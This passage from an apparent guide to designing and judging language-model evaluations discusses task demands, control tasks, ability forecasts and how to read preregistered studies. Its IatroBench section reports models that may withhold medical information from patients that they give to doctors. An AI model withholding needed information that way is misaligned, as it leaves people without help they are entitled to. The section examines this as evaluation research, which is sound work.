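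Part of the pattern in the first two rows could come from guessing. Hu and Frank measured the gap for three of the four abilities as a difference in log odds, where the log odds of an accuracy *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose a model solves 5% of the problems and guesses on the rest. It scores about 5% when it has to write the answer, but 52.5% when it has to choose between two, a gap of 3.0 in log odds. A model that solves 90% scores 90% and 95%, a gap of 0.7. The gap shrinks even though neither model had trouble with the task demands. This problem doesn't affect the grammar test, where both versions offer two choices, or the word test, where Hu and Frank compared probabilities directly. Those two tests are therefore better evidence that task demands hide more of a small model's ability.

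Choosing an answer from a list isn't always easier for a model than writing one. Hu and Frank mention a study by West and colleagues in which models were better at writing answers than at choosing them from lists with deliberately tempting wrong options. A researcher can't assume which format is less demanding and should test both on items that the model can certainly do.

The main risk of lowering demands is that the new test may no longer require the ability. If the researcher asks the model to choose between 8 and 3 as the last digit of a chain, the model only needs to track whether the total is odd or even. That is much easier than working out the digit, and guessing would score 50%. Offering two odd or two even digits would remove this shortcut, but guessing would still score 50%. The researcher could instead keep all ten digits and compare the probabilities that the model gives them,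 which avoids format errors and means that guessing would score only 10%.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Models differ in how much practice they have had with a kind of test. A model that has seen thousands of multiple-choice questions in training may beat one that knows just as much but has seen few. To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt gave every model the same extra practice before testing it in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025).

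They compared 56 models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on the GSM8K word problems. To separate the effect of a model's date from the effect of its size and the length of its training, they fitted the equation

*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r*

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the amount of computation used in the initial training, and *r* is the chance level. Accuracy starts to rise above chance when log *C* passes *c*ₑ, and α is how steeply it rises. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computation.

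Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models were 7.3 points ahead of older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points ahead on GSM8K. They then trained all 56 models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests before retesting them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics examples before retesting on GSM8K. Both gaps fell to 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

On the knowledge tests, much of the original gap seems to have come from the answer format. In the usual version of MMLU, the prompt lists four options and the model picks a letter. In a "cloze" version, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried both formats on MMLU, ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI-3) and HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

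| Questions | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap, picking a letter | Gap, picking a letter after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 6.8 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The first two MMLU figures come from a separate comparison of the formats, so the gap is 6.8 points instead of 7.3. The older models apparently knew about as much as the newer ones but were worse at picking letters. This supports Hu and Frank's argument with a larger set of models and fits the earlier result for GPT-2 Small, which scored far below chance on colour questions that had to be answered with a letter.

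Preparation also changes the model size at which an ability seems to appear. Among the older models, accuracy on MMLU began to rise above chance at about the training compute of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After the models were trained on 64,000 examples, accuracy began to rise at about the training compute of a Pythia model with 410 million. A small model that scores at chance on MMLU may therefore still have some of the knowledge the test requires.

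Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran a positive control for the method. They trained copies of the older models on the practice questions, which put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K. They then gave both groups the same further training, and the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test. The method can therefore remove an advantage that is known to come from practice. Accuracy still rose steadily with the amount of computation after the extra training, so the method doesn't simply make all models equal.

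It is less certain that the training revealed abilities the models already had. For MMLU, the cloze results suggest that it did, because the older models already matched the newer ones when they didn't have to pick a letter. There is no similar evidence for GSM8K. Training a model on 600,000 mathematics examples could easily teach it mathematics, and newer models may have learned theirs in the same way. Equal preparation shows how good the models are after the same practice, but a model that does well may not have been able to do the task beforehand.

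In the arithmetic experiment, this method would help the researcher compare how much accuracy two models lose when they can't write out their working. If one has often practised giving bare one-digit answers and the other hasn't, the second will probably lose more for that reason alone. The researcher could train both on the same set of single-step sums with one-digit answers before running the experiment. Many companies don't let outsiders train their models, but the researcher can at least put the same worked examples in both prompts, though this prepares the models much less than training on 100,000 questions would.

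### Matched control tasks

A matched control task has the same format, length and instructions as the main task but leaves out the critical step. It shows whether the model can cope with everything else. For the six-step chains, where the critical step is carrying a total from one operation to the next, a pair might look like this:

- **Chain:** Start at 7. Add 5. Multiply by 3. Subtract 8. Add 4. Multiply by 7. Subtract 9. Give the last digit.
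- **Control:** Start at 7. Add 5. Multiply by 3. Subtract 8. Add 4. Start again at 6. Add 9. Give the last digit.

The answer to both the chain and the control is 5. Each has six instructions after the start and requires a one-digit answer, but the control needs only one sum, 6 + 9. If a model scores 92% on controls and 20% on chains, its failures on the chains can't come mainly from prompt length, the answer format or difficulty with single sums. It is probably failing to carry the total forward. If it instead scores only 35% on the controls, something that both tasks share is causing trouble, and the chain score is weak evidence about the model's ability to chain sums.

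Component checks can't replace this control, because a question about a single step is much shorter than the full task. A model might get 7 + 5 right when that is the whole question but get it wrong when the sum is part of a long list of instructions.

Controls can also help interpret a drop in accuracy. Suppose the ban on written working lowers accuracy on chains from 80% to 30%, and accuracy on controls from 98% to 88%. The controls need almost no working, so their 10-point drop probably comes from other effects of the ban, such as more invalid answers. Subtracting it from the 50-point drop on chains leaves about 40 points for the loss of working. Alternatively, if the other effects spoil the same share of answers in both tasks, they alone would lower chain accuracy to 80% × 88/98, or about 72%, which leaves 42 points for the loss of working. The two estimates are close here, but they can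 differ more when the controls lose a lot of accuracy, so the plan should say which method the researcher will use.

The control may differ from the main task in ways the researcher didn't intend. The instruction "Start again at 6" never appears in the chains, and a model that ignored it would get most of the controls wrong even if it could do everything the chains require. A control can also be so easy that it hides a problem. A model could score 100% on the controls, with and without working, and still have a small difficulty with the answer format that shows up only on harder items.

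Passing the control rules out other explanations for failure, but it doesn't show that the model can do chains. This makes the control more useful for showing that a task is beyond a model's ability than for showing that the model can do it. To test whether the model can do it, the researcher needs a positive control that keeps the critical step but makes success likely, such as a two-step chain. If the model fails that too, small errors adding up are probably not the only reason for its low score on six steps.

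### Predicting success from other tasks

A researcher could also use a model's record on other tasks to estimate whether a task is within its ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025 preprint; published in *Nature* in 2026) does this by describing tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Each scale has written criteria for how much an item demands, and runs from 0 to "5 or above". The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, several fields of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the item is. A language model used the criteria to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks.

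Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on each of 18 scales by plotting its accuracy against the demand level on that scale, using only items whose other demands are no higher than that level. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, and the 18 abilities form its ability profile. In their simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the item's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability on that scale is 2.

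The volume scale is particularly relevant to chained arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues point out that ten easy additions, scored as correct only if all ten are right, are much harder than one, although none of them requires better arithmetic. A six-step chain would likewise rate low for quantitative reasoning and higher for volume, so a rating based only on the difficulty of the sums would make the chain look easier than it is.

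To make the predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model. Each program received an item's 18 ratings, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimated the chance that the model would get the item right. The researchers compared these programs with two predictors that used only the text of the question. One was a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for the purpose, and the other used average word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings.

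The table shows the predictions' AUROC, averaged over 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen item the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen item it got wrong. A useless predictor scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Information used | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
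|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, as average word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, reading the question worked as well as using the ratings. On entirely new benchmarks, the ratings were clearly better, while the word vectors did slightly worse than guessing. Even with the ratings, the AUROC was 0.75, so about one pair in four was in the wrong order.

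Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* paper for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. The closest figures in the preprint are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for new items from familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.82. AUROC also differs from accuracy. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of all the items correctly, so predicting success every time would have been right 84% of the time but had an AUROC of only 0.5.

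For a competence gate, the researcher needs to predict the model's average accuracy over a set of items, so the predictions need to be well calibrated. For example, the model should correctly answer about 70% of the items that the predictor gave a 70% chance of success. With demand ratings, the average calibration error was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 points on new tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. These averages are encouraging, but the error on a particular task could be much larger.

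The set also has few very hard items, and predictions for reasoning models got worse on new benchmarks. For o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71. Models have improved a lot since o1, so the method now needs harder items. Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second set of criteria for items now rated 5 or above.

Other researchers have looked for a few underlying capabilities that explain scores on many benchmarks. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues describe two such studies. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor. Either result gives at most a rough idea of how a model will do on a new task. The "observational scaling laws" of Ruan and colleagues relate underlying capabilities to the computation used in training. They can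 forecast a new model's average score on a benchmark if the analysis already includes that benchmark and other models from the same family. This could help a researcher who registers an experiment for the next model release and wants to know whether that model is likely to pass the gate, but only if the task has been tested before.

Descriptions of whole tasks are a poor basis for forecasts. Nadaf's predictions for 12 word tasks were all too low, and a general label such as "reasoning" can be even less informative. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another, because the tests require very different things. Before relying on a forecast, the researcher should at least rate individual items and check the predictions against a small pilot.

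A forecast is most useful when it disagrees with the measured score. If the ratings predict 75% on the six-step chains and the model scores 27%, the researcher should look for a fault in the test or a demand of the task that the ratings missed. If the ratings predict 30%, more prompt changes are less likely to help. The forecast is only a reason to investigate, so a model that fails the gate still fails even if the ratings predicted 75%.

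### Choosing a method when accuracy is low

Even when a model has been shown to have an ability, its accuracy in the main experiment may be too low to show much of an effect. Suppose the model that solved 27% of the chains solves 80% after training on a few single-step sums. This is good evidence that it could do chains all along. But if the main run uses the untrained model, its base accuracy is still 27%, and removing all of its skill would lower accuracy by only 17 points. To make a larger drop possible, the researcher has to use the trained model in both conditions, and the result then applies to the trained model.

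Researchers should therefore choose a method based on what they want to claim. In the table, a positive result means that accuracy rises, the model passes the control, or the forecast is high.

| Method | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts or a different harness | The model can do the task with this set-up. | These set-ups weren't enough. Others might be. | The prompt or tools do the work. |
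| Training on a few examples | The model probably had the ability already, especially if the examples leave out the critical step. | The ability is absent or hard to bring out. | The training teaches the task. |
| Lower task demands | The model has at least the ability that the simpler test requires. | The demands that changed weren't the main obstacle. | The simpler test allows guessing or a shortcut. |
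| Equal preparation | The model can do the task after this much practice. | It falls short even with the practice that other models had. | Practice hides differences in what the models could do before. |
| Matched control | Format, length and instructions don't explain a low score on the main task. | Something that both tasks share causes trouble, so the main score is hard to interpret. | The control differs in more than the critical step. |
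| Demand ratings | A low score is surprising, so the test may have a fault. | A low score is what one would expect. | The ratings miss what makes the task hard. |

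## Judging a finished preregistered study

A preregistered study can still report a test that nobody registered, or claim that a change has no effect when the model could never do the task. A reader can catch most of these problems by opening the registration next to the paper and checking five things:

1. Compare the time of the registration with the time of the first data.
2. Find the competence gate in the registered text, not only in the paper.
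3. Count the pilot runs, the exclusions and the items that remain.
4. Match each registered test with the test that the researchers ran.
5. For every claim of no effect, check that the model could do the task.

### Following the procedure

In the single-author preprint *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) tested whether language models know dated figures in Norwegian law, such as tax rates and age limits. The study had two runs, each with its own registration on a public archive. The first registration appeared about 13 minutes before the first attempt to run a model, and the second 79 seconds before. Such short gaps are fine. But Nicolaysen wrote the second registration after seeing the first run's results on the same items, so the second run's predictions were not blind.

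If a gate appears only in the paper, the researcher may have chosen it to remove awkward results. In a comparison of the two written forms of Norwegian, Nicolaysen added a rule after the analysis against interpreting results from any model with more than half of its answers unreadable. The rule removed two results that supported a registered hypothesis, so it doesn't look self-serving, but it would be more convincing if it had been in the registration.

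Counting the items is simple but easy to skip. If the arithmetic plan specified 500 items and the paper analyses 463, the reader needs to know why the other 37 are missing and whether the researcher removed them before seeing the scores. Nicolaysen started with 916 items and excluded 36, all on a list published with the first registration. Matching the planned tests to the reported ones can also reveal a missing test. Nicolaysen reports that neither run tested one of the four hypotheses, which compared amounts with legal deadlines, because the benchmark contained no deadlines.

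### Four verdicts

The arithmetic plan predicts a drop of more than 5 points and uses a 90% confidence interval. The study has four possible outcomes.

| Verdict | Example | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The interval for the drop runs from 9 to 19 points. | The ban lowers this model's accuracy by more than 5 points. |
| Fail | The interval runs from −2 to 4 points. | Any drop is smaller than the plan predicted. |
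| Inconclusive | The interval runs from 2 to 10 points. | The drop could be smaller or larger than 5 points. |
| Not tested | The model solves 54 of the 200 gate items. | The study has no evidence about the drop. |

Some studies use "fail" to mean that a result missed at least one requirement for a pass. Such a failure doesn't show that there is no effect, so the reader has to look up the registered definition.

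Nicolaysen's rules for the second run distinguish "inconclusive" from "no effect of interest", which applies when the interval excludes the smallest effect that matters. But the rules for comparing the two written forms of Norwegian didn't require that a model be able to do the task. NorMistral 7B gave unreadable answers 99.7% of the time and got almost nothing right in either form, so the difference between the forms was tiny. The model therefore received the verdict "no effect of interest" when it should have received "not tested".

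The first run had a similar problem. Its main hypothesis was that models give outdated figures more often when the law changed after their training data ended. The only model it could formally test was Haiku 4.5, which answered 0.5% of the items correctly and gave no outdated figures, whether the law had changed before or after its training data ended. The difference was therefore zero, which Nicolaysen acknowledges is uninformative.

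A pass can also be weaker than it looks. In the second run, outdated answers were 17.8 points more common after the cutoff, which was enough to pass. But figures that changed recently tend to have more old values, so a wrong guess is more likely to match one of them. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent old value, as a registered check required, the difference fell to 3.9 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 12.7. Nicolaysen therefore doesn't regard the support as robust.

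### The masking study

*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, a single-author preprint by Marincat, reports on 60 small systems that do chained arithmetic modulo 17. Each system runs four modules in sequence, all built from the same language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The first module receives a starting number, each of the others receives one operation, and they pass on their results as lists of numbers. For example, if the start is 2 and the operations are "times 5 plus 6" twice and then "times 3 plus 12", the values are 2, 16, 1 and 15. With 17 possible answers, guessing scores 5.9%.

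Marincat tested whether the systems learn better with masking, which lets each module read only its own instruction. The main test used combinations of two or three operations that did not occur in training. Each of the five conditions had 12 systems. In some conditions, labels marked each module's own instruction. In the last, meaningless filler text replaced the other modules' instructions.

| What each module could read | Median accuracy, two operations | Median accuracy, three operations | Systems with at least 70% on both |
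|---|---|---|---|
| Own instruction | 100% | 100% | 12 of 12 |
| Own instruction, with label | 100% | 100% | 12 of 12 |
| All instructions | 11.6% | 8.3% | 0 of 12 |
| All instructions, with labels | 15.4% | 14.1% | 0 of 12 |
| Own instruction and filler, with labels | 94.2% | 95.1% | 7 of 12 |

Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is What You Learn*, had already found median advantages for masking of 76 points on two operations and about 60 on three. But the registered criteria also required a median accuracy of at least 0.70 on three operations, and the result was 0.6988. Such a narrow miss is hardly evidence against a 60-point advantage, but it is still a failure under the registered rule. Marincat left the verdict unchanged, kept the 0.70 floor, and repeated the test with new operations and new systems, without pooling the two sets of results.

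The main result met all its conditions for a pass, both with labels and without. The masked system had to win by at least 20 points on both tests in 11 of 12 matched pairs, and the smallest advantage in the labelled pairs was 39 points. The masked systems also had to reach the 0.70 competence floor, with none below 0.40. Without that floor, masking could have passed even if the masked systems did badly, as long as the systems they were paired with did worse. Finally, accuracy had to fall close to chance when Marincat cut the messages between modules.

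However, the 60 systems are not 60 independent tests, because they came from six random starting points and learned the same 12 operations. The result is strong evidence that masking helps in this set-up, but much weaker evidence about larger models or other tasks.

Masking hides the other instructions from a module, but it also shows the module which instruction is its own. The labels were meant to separate these two explanations by giving the unmasked systems the same information. To test whether those systems used the labels, Marincat moved the labels and checked whether the answers changed accordingly. To pass, at least 11 of the 12 systems had to follow the labels at least 90% of the time. None did. They followed the labels 3.8% to 6.0% of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

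Adding labels to the unmasked systems also didn't produce the registered improvement in any of the 12 pairs. But the systems never learned to use the labels, so this result doesn't show that information about its own instruction is useless to a module. Marincat suggests that the systems could ignore the labels because each module's instruction was always in the same position.

The filler condition was meant to show whether masking helps by hiding the content of the other instructions. The median difference between the masked and filler systems was only 5.8 points on two operations and 4.9 on three. This is weak evidence that filler works as well as masking, because five of the 12 filler systems did not learn the task properly and the average differences were 35 and 41 points. The comparison of filler with full visibility was just as unclear. Neither comparison met the registered requirements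 for an effect, and because the systems also failed the competence requirements, Marincat could not claim that there was no effect either. The study therefore confirms that masking helps but does not show why it helps.

The comparison of masked systems with and without labels is more informative. Both groups were competent and their median difference was zero, so Marincat concludes that the labels are redundant under masking. That is reasonable if it means masked systems can do this task without labels. But with accuracy at 100%, labels could not have improved it, so the result doesn't show whether they would help on a harder task.

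Marincat had planned to run the main evaluation only after all 60 systems had finished training. Instead, the software evaluated each system as soon as it was ready, so 59 of the 60 evaluations ran early, and Marincat saw summaries before the final verdict. Someone who sees early results can stop at a favourable moment, drop systems or change a rule. But Marincat had archived the code and thresholds before drawing the experiment's random numbers, and it reported all 60 systems. The smallest advantage was 39 points and only 20 were required, so the early evaluation does little damage to the main result. It would matter much more if the result had been as close to the threshold as 0.6988 was to 0.70.

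Marincat also corrected the expected number of questions in a side test from 1,224 to 2,448 after seeing results, because an old formula had assumed two sets of wordings instead of four. No score depended on the number, so disclosing the correction is enough. The missing records of some equipment checks are a little more serious, because those checks included a test of whether the masks hid the other instructions. But a leaking mask would have made the masked systems more like the unmasked ones, so a leak is unlikely to explain such a large advantage.

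### Registering after seeing some scores

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* was registered after some of Qwen-7B's accuracies on GSM8K and MMLU were known, and the registration discloses this. The prediction that written reasoning would help greatly with mathematics was therefore not fully blind for that model. But the other two models gained 60 and 54 points on GSM8K, so the finding doesn't depend on Qwen-7B.

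Another prediction was that models would do at least as well on MMLU without written reasoning as with it. All three scored 2.4 to 4.6 points higher with it, and the paper calls the prediction falsified. That is fair for Qwen-7B, whose gain was significant even after correction for multiple tests. The other two models' gains were not significant, so "inconclusive" would be more accurate for them.

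The paper also suggests that high scores may have hidden a harmful effect of written reasoning on easy questions. But a ceiling effect hides improvement, and the models scored 82% to 95% on school science questions without reasoning, which left plenty of room for scores to fall. The high scores weaken only the claim that reasoning brings no benefit on those questions.

The study fell well short of its registered target for agreement between raters. The author had given each set of questions a label for the kind of computation it requires, and a separate language model labelled 964 individual items. The target was a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but the result was 0.293. Their labels matched on 96% of the GSM8K items but only 1.5% of the school science items. Claims about specific kinds of computation therefore have little support. The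 measured gains from written reasoning are unaffected, because they don't depend on the labels.

The author then used the second model's labels to rank programming problems as deep as mathematics problems, which could have affected the correlation between depth and the gain from reasoning. Based on the published gains, the correlation is 0.66 with this ranking and would be 0.83 if programming had stayed in the middle, where the study's original classification put it, so the change didn't help the hypothesis.

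### When the registered test gives a different answer

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested whether six models leave out medical information that a person needs. Each response received an omission score from 0 (a workable answer) to 4 (no help). The first hypothesis was that every model's median score would be above 0.5.

Gringras registered a test on the average score for each medical scenario, excluding empty responses. The published analysis treated every response as a separate observation and gave empty ones the worst score, 4. All six models pass the published test, but only five pass the registered one, where GPT-5.2 has a p-value of 0.08. Without its 18 empty responses, GPT-5.2's average omission score falls from 1.13 to 0.64. Most empty responses in the main run had reached the token limit, so they may reflect the set-up rather than a decision to withhold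 anything. The result to report is therefore five out of six, with GPT-5.2 inconclusive. Gringras discloses both versions in a table that lists each registered test beside the one actually run.

The second hypothesis was that models give patients less information than they give doctors about the same problem. The doctor's version is a positive control, because a model that gives a doctor the information must have it. Across five models, omission scores were 0.38 higher for patients. Llama 4 scored badly on both versions (2.53 and 2.15), so its gap doesn't show whether it withheld information or lacked it.

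Two other deviations weaken this result. The registration excluded pilot data, but 540 of the 785 scores came from a pilot. Gringras also skipped a registered check of the main grader against physicians. That grader was Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and its scores showed a gap of 0.65 in its own responses. An independent grader's scores showed a gap of only 0.06 in Opus's responses and 0.83 in Llama 4's. The independent grader's overall gap of 0.22 is still statistically significant, but most of it comes from Llama 4, which may lack the relevant knowledge. The evidence that capable models withhold information from patients is therefore much weaker than the evidence for an overall gap.

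Gringras also predicted that models with more safety training would show a larger gap. The correlation was 0.10, and the paper lists the hypothesis as "not supported", but the result is inconclusive. With only five models, the correlation would have had to exceed 0.90 to be significant, and a separate test couldn't show that it was close to zero.

### When repeated measurements disagree

A model can be competent and still give unstable measurements. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to test whether a model can tell from part of a worked solution whether the final answer will be right. They first checked whether repeated measurements ranked the same candidate solutions in the same order. Their preregistration required a median correlation of 0.90, but the result was 0.40. In a second campaign with a new method, the agreement rate for identical requests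 on the next day had to be 0.99 but was only 0.78.

The requests all arrived and the answers had the right format, so ordinary software checks showed nothing wrong. But Zhu and Zhang stopped both campaigns, so their hypothesis was not tested. The failure is evidence against these measurements, but not against the idea that models can judge partial solutions.

Part of the trouble was that the candidate solutions had nearly identical scores, which differed by far less than the random variation between measurements. Later repeats agreed at 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 on different days, so waiting a day wasn't the cause. The variation probably comes partly from shared servers, where processing many customers' requests together can slightly change the calculations. On Zhu and Zhang's own server, heavy traffic increased disagreement 8.4-fold. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the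 calls would have shown that both gates were out of reach.

How stable a study's results need to be depends on its claim. Suppose in the arithmetic experiment, 50 of the 500 answers switched at random between right and wrong on an identical repeat. Most of the changes would cancel out, so overall accuracy would typically move by only about 1.4 points. But a list of which chains the ban had spoiled would contain many errors.

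### Which deviations weaken a finding

A deviation from the registered plan weakens a finding if it could have changed the verdict, especially if the researcher already knew some of the results. If the registered and altered analyses disagree, the registered one determines the verdict, and the altered one is exploratory. If a deviation couldn't have affected the scores, the researcher only needs to disclose it.

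A long list of deviations isn't a bad sign in itself. Nicolaysen lists 30 deviations and amendments, many as minor as a different folder for the log files. Three models dropped out of the second run because they were unavailable to new users or exceeded a free quota. Losing them reduced the evidence, but the reasons had nothing to do with their answers. It was more serious that Nicolaysen published the first run's list of models only after the analysis, because a researcher could use the delay to leave out models with unwelcome results. The delay did limited damage because the first run supported none of the hypotheses.

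The same distinctions would apply to deviations in the arithmetic experiment.

| Deviation | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|
| The script crashes, and the researcher restarts it with the same items and prompts. | None, but the paper should mention it. |
| The money runs out after 400 items, before anyone has seen the scores. | The result is less precise but not biased. |
| The researcher stops after 400 items because the drop already looks large. | The drop may be too high, and the registered interval is no longer reliable. |
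| The researcher changes how invalid answers count after comparing both rules. | The registered rule determines the verdict. |
| The model solves 133 gate items, and the researcher lowers the threshold from 140 to 130. | The registered hypothesis counts as not tested, and the main run is exploratory. |
| The researcher leaves out a registered test without explanation. | The reader should suspect an unwelcome result and give the remaining tests less weight. |
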